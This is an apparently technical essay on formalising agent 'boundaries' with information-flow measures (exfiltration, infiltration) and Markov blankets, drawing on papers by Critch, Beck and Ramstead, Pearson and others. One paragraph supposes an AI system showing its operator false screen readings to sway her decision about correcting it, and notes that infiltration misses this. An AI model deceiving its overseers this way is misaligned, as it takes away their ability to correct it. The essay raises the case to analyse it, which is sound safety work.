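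For exfiltration, the first input is V and the second is everything else. The open action and the old copy each involve 1 bit of redundant information, which exfiltration excludes, while the masked leak involves 1 bit of joint information, which exfiltration includes. James and colleagues suggest counting only unique information as flow, though they note that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it. Unique information would still be the wrong quantity for secrecy, because L learns v from the open action whether or not A also holds a copy.

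Dropping the conditions altogether creates a different problem. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) points out that plain mutual information between one process's past and another's present can't distinguish a new flow from information they already shared. This is a problem for measuring flow, but not for deciding whether L knows v.

Exfiltration also depends on where the mask k is, even though L sees a fair random bit in every version. If k is in V along with v, exfiltration is still 1 bit, because the output reveals whether two bits in V agree, though it reveals nothing about v itself. If the channel instead tosses a coin for k and keeps no record, exfiltration is zero.

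### What a definition based on knowledge needs

To say whether L has learned H's secret, an analyst has to specify four things that exfiltration leaves out or fixes in advance:

- *The observer.* In the masked leak, the answer depends on whether L also holds k.
- *The observer's view.* This includes what L remembers.
- *The observer's prior.* If L's prior dates from after it saw the old copy, L learns nothing new, although it knows v. To ask whether the secret is out, the analyst needs a prior from before L saw the copy.
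- *The private part of V.* This may be v alone or everything in V, a choice that f-secrecy makes explicit.

Critch's measure also requires a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a wire carries each person's status straight from V to E. Exfiltration is only about 0.011 bits, because the answer is nearly always "no", yet the wire completely exposes a person who has the disease. If the distribution gave the disease probability zero, exfiltration would be zero. Two people can therefore agree on the facts about the wire but disagree on the number of bits, which weakens the case that boundaries are easier to check than preferences.

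### Being changed without being known

Infiltration has no counterpart in definitions of secrecy. Suppose V contains a fair bit v, and E contains an independent fair bit e. If something in the environment bypasses P and replaces v with v XOR e, infiltration is 1 bit, because someone who knew v could work out e from the new value.

Suppose L changes H's value v by combining it with e. If L knows only e and H remembers only the new value, neither learns anything about the other, even though L has changed H's state. If L had replaced v with e instead, L would know the new value, which would violate a definition of secrecy. But the harm to H would be the same if L immediately forgot e and so no longer knew that value.

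Definitions based on knowledge also have trouble with direction. H and L can come to hold the same bit in four ways.

| What happens | Exfiltration | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| H perceives L's bit through P | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| H announces its own bit through A | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| L reads the bit straight from V | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| L writes the bit straight into V | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Independence fails in the same way in all four cases, and f-secrecy for H's bit also fails, because L knows that bit in every row. Only the measures of flow distinguish ordinary perception and speech from mind-reading and mind control.

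*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), which summarizes Critch's definition, counts only infiltration as a boundary violation and treats exfiltration as a matter of privacy. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) compares the two sides of a boundary to read and write permissions on a computer, where reading is the ability to observe something and writing is the ability to control it. This comparison suggests using a measure of flow to test whether someone has written to H's mind, since that is a question about causes. Testing whether someone has read H's secret would instead mean examining what that person now knows.

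Infiltration also misses a case, though, which mirrors the open action. Critch says that a corrigible AI system must not interfere with people's perceptions while they decide whether to correct it. But if the system shows its operator false readings on a screen, they reach her through P, so infiltration is zero even if they determine what she decides. In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a reader similarly says that it doesn't help much to know that attackers can get in only by the expected route. Ruling out deception requires a condition on what comes through P as well as on what bypasses it.

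### Can a Markov blanket mark out an agent?

Before calculating either quantity, we must decide which parts of the world are V, A, P and E. Critch describes A and P together as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets, so once we know the blanket, learning about one side gives us no more information about the other. Judea Pearl introduced the idea for networks of random variables. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later applied it to living things in his *free energy principle*, according to which we can treat a system with a blanket as drawing inferences about its surroundings.

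One objection to treating Markov blankets as boundaries is that agents move. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may jump in either of two directions, depending on a stimulus. Suppose each variable describes a small region of space at a particular time. A blanket is a fixed set of such variables, so it can't depend on which way the grasshopper jumps. If we draw it around one landing place, it sometimes misses the grasshopper, and if we draw it around both, it always includes a region where the grasshopper isn't.

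The usual reply is that the variables need not describe places. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin" is a valid random variable wherever the grasshopper jumps. Demski no longer endorses the general objection, according to *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*. However, we must already know how to find the grasshopper to measure its temperature, so the blanket can't be what identifies the grasshopper. A variable that follows a moving body may also have no clear place in a causal model of the regions the body passes through, and Critch needs causal directions to distinguish A from P.

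*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding objects. It uses observations of many small elements to label each one as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow an object that moves or exchanges matter with its surroundings. It correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse and a simulated cell, among other examples.

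A blanket can be defined to separate complete histories. Suppose H told L something yesterday, and both remember it today. H's mouth is now closed, so the present state of the boundary doesn't explain why their memories match. The boundary's history does, because it includes what H said. Beck and Ramstead point out that a system can have a blanket in this sense without having one at any single moment. Critch's measure avoids the problem of shared memories because it conditions on what the environment already contains. For the same reason, it misses the old copy of v.

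A test on simulated organisms shows how much depends on the choice of boundary. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated two chemicals that form spots, which grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die. Using about 96,000 observations of spots, Pearson measured the dependence between the concentration in a spot's core and that in a ring just outside it, in *nats* (each about 1.44 bits).

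| What we already know | Dependence between inside and outside |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.075 nats |
| concentrations at the edge of the spot | 0.061 nats |
| net flow of each chemical across the edge | 0.130 nats |

Neither choice of boundary comes close to separating the inside from the outside, and knowing the flow makes the dependence between them stronger. Pearson explains that the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so if the flow is fixed, a higher concentration on one side means a higher concentration on the other. Similarly, in the masked leak, fixing v XOR k links v and k.

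A thicker boundary does separate the inside of the spot from the outside. Given the state of a band outside the spot about as wide as the spot's radius, the dependence between the inside and the region beyond the band falls to 0.005 nats or less. But an even thinner band separates empty disks of the same size from their surroundings, so the separation comes mostly from how chemicals diffuse and is little help in locating an organism. Pearson tested the separation at single moments and used averages in place of complete states, so these figures are not values of exfiltration.

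Having a blanket is also not enough to make something an agent. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* observes that a rock has a clear boundary, which generally lasts longer than a living thing's. Beck and Ramstead say that a blanket indicates only one possible way to divide a system in two. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise treats blankets as a way to redescribe agents that we have already identified on other grounds, such as how they maintain and control themselves. This seems the most defensible use of blankets, since they can help us say what crosses an agent's boundary once we have identified the agent.

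Other recent papers differ on whether separation has to be complete. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) assumes complete separation. In its model, an agent and its environment affect each other only through "ports", and the two conditions that express this resemble zero infiltration and zero exfiltration. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, instead scores each point in space from 0 to 1 by how well a local blanket separates inside from outside.

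*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) looks for agents in unlabelled data. The program groups variables that share information, tests whether each group has a blanket that leaks no more than a small amount, ε, and tries fewer groups if the test fails. It merges agents that interact, and also agents that behave identically, such as solar panels in the same sunlight. One panel's state can be learned from another's, even though nothing flows between them.

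Allowing a small leak makes sense for finding agents, since no physical wall is perfect. It is riskier as a standard for secrecy, because a leak of ε = 0.001 bits per step could reveal a 64-bit key in 64,000 steps.

There is also a dispute about how to divide the boundary. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, in a comment on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, objects that both sides seem to control some features of a boundary, while neither side controls others. Critch replies that one could assign each feature to A or P with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The assignment affects how much exfiltration is measured. Suppose a poker player blushes when he has a good hand, and his opponent sees it. The opponent learns the same thing however the blush is assigned, but exfiltration is zero if the blush belongs to A and positive if it belongs to P, because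 V has then affected P without going through A.

### Crossings that the agent allows

Something can cross an agent's boundary without violating it. Critch imagines two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex's DNA enters Bailey, but Critch counts this as respecting Bailey's boundary because Bailey's own decision rule keeps working and leads it to open up. The formula for infiltration measures how much came in, but not whether Bailey let it in.

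The distinction matters for any system that enforces boundaries. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), the AI safety researcher davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to have a surgeon remove a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation. Davidad would like a theory of "boundary protocols" that covers such cases, but doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics.

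A simple attempt is to make consent one of H's actions and ignore crossings while A is "open". This gives the right answer for the surgeon but not for a fraudster who lies to get the patient's consent. The lie comes in through P, so infiltration is zero until the patient agrees, and the rule ignores any infiltration after that. As with the bribed official, we need to know what caused the permission, as well as whether it was given. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* includes a comment with a similar warning that consent doesn't always cancel a violation.

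Consent also has a scope. Critch describes a customer who lets an electrician into her home to fix a thermostat. If he uses the thermostat to send messages from her email account, he has gone beyond what she agreed to, even though he has touched only electrical equipment. Critch wants AI systems to work within such limits.

Letting someone in doesn't determine what they may learn. An electrician may see a letter from a hospital on the kitchen table while doing the work the customer asked for. A policy about what crosses the boundary permits his visit but doesn't limit what he learns during it. A policy about knowledge, such as C-secrecy, can allow him to learn where the wires run but not what is in the letter. The customer then has to put the letter away before he arrives.

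### Conduct in plain view

L may also work out H's secret from what H does openly. Suppose V contains a bit that represents H's true opinion, and each of H's public actions matches that opinion with probability 0.6. If 60 of 100 actions point to one opinion and 40 to the other, the odds in favour of the first rise by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. L is then nearly certain, but exfiltration is zero at every step because everything L saw came through A.

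As with Sam and the survey, one can argue that this is not a violation because H has no claim over what L concludes. A neighbour who guesses from a woman's shopping that she is pregnant has not broken into anything. Yet the result for H may be the same as if L had read her mind. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad's interviewer suggests that other agents are sovereign, from our point of view, only as long as we lack information about their inner states. If we could scan and simulate someone's brain, we could no longer treat them as separate.

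The neighbour seems to have learned a secret without violating a boundary. That is harder to say of a company that records millions of people's actions to infer what they want to hide. The information takes the same route in both cases, so a definition based on exfiltration can't distinguish them. Measuring knowledge can show how much more the company learns, but not whether it was entitled to learn it.

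H can make such inferences harder by changing how she acts. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* notes that people who don't want others to predict them will probably take evasive action. If H is equally likely to hold either opinion, her first action gives L about 0.03 bits of information about which one she holds. If she acts at random instead, L gets none. Exfiltration is zero in both cases, so H needs a measure of what L can infer to tell whether her precautions work.
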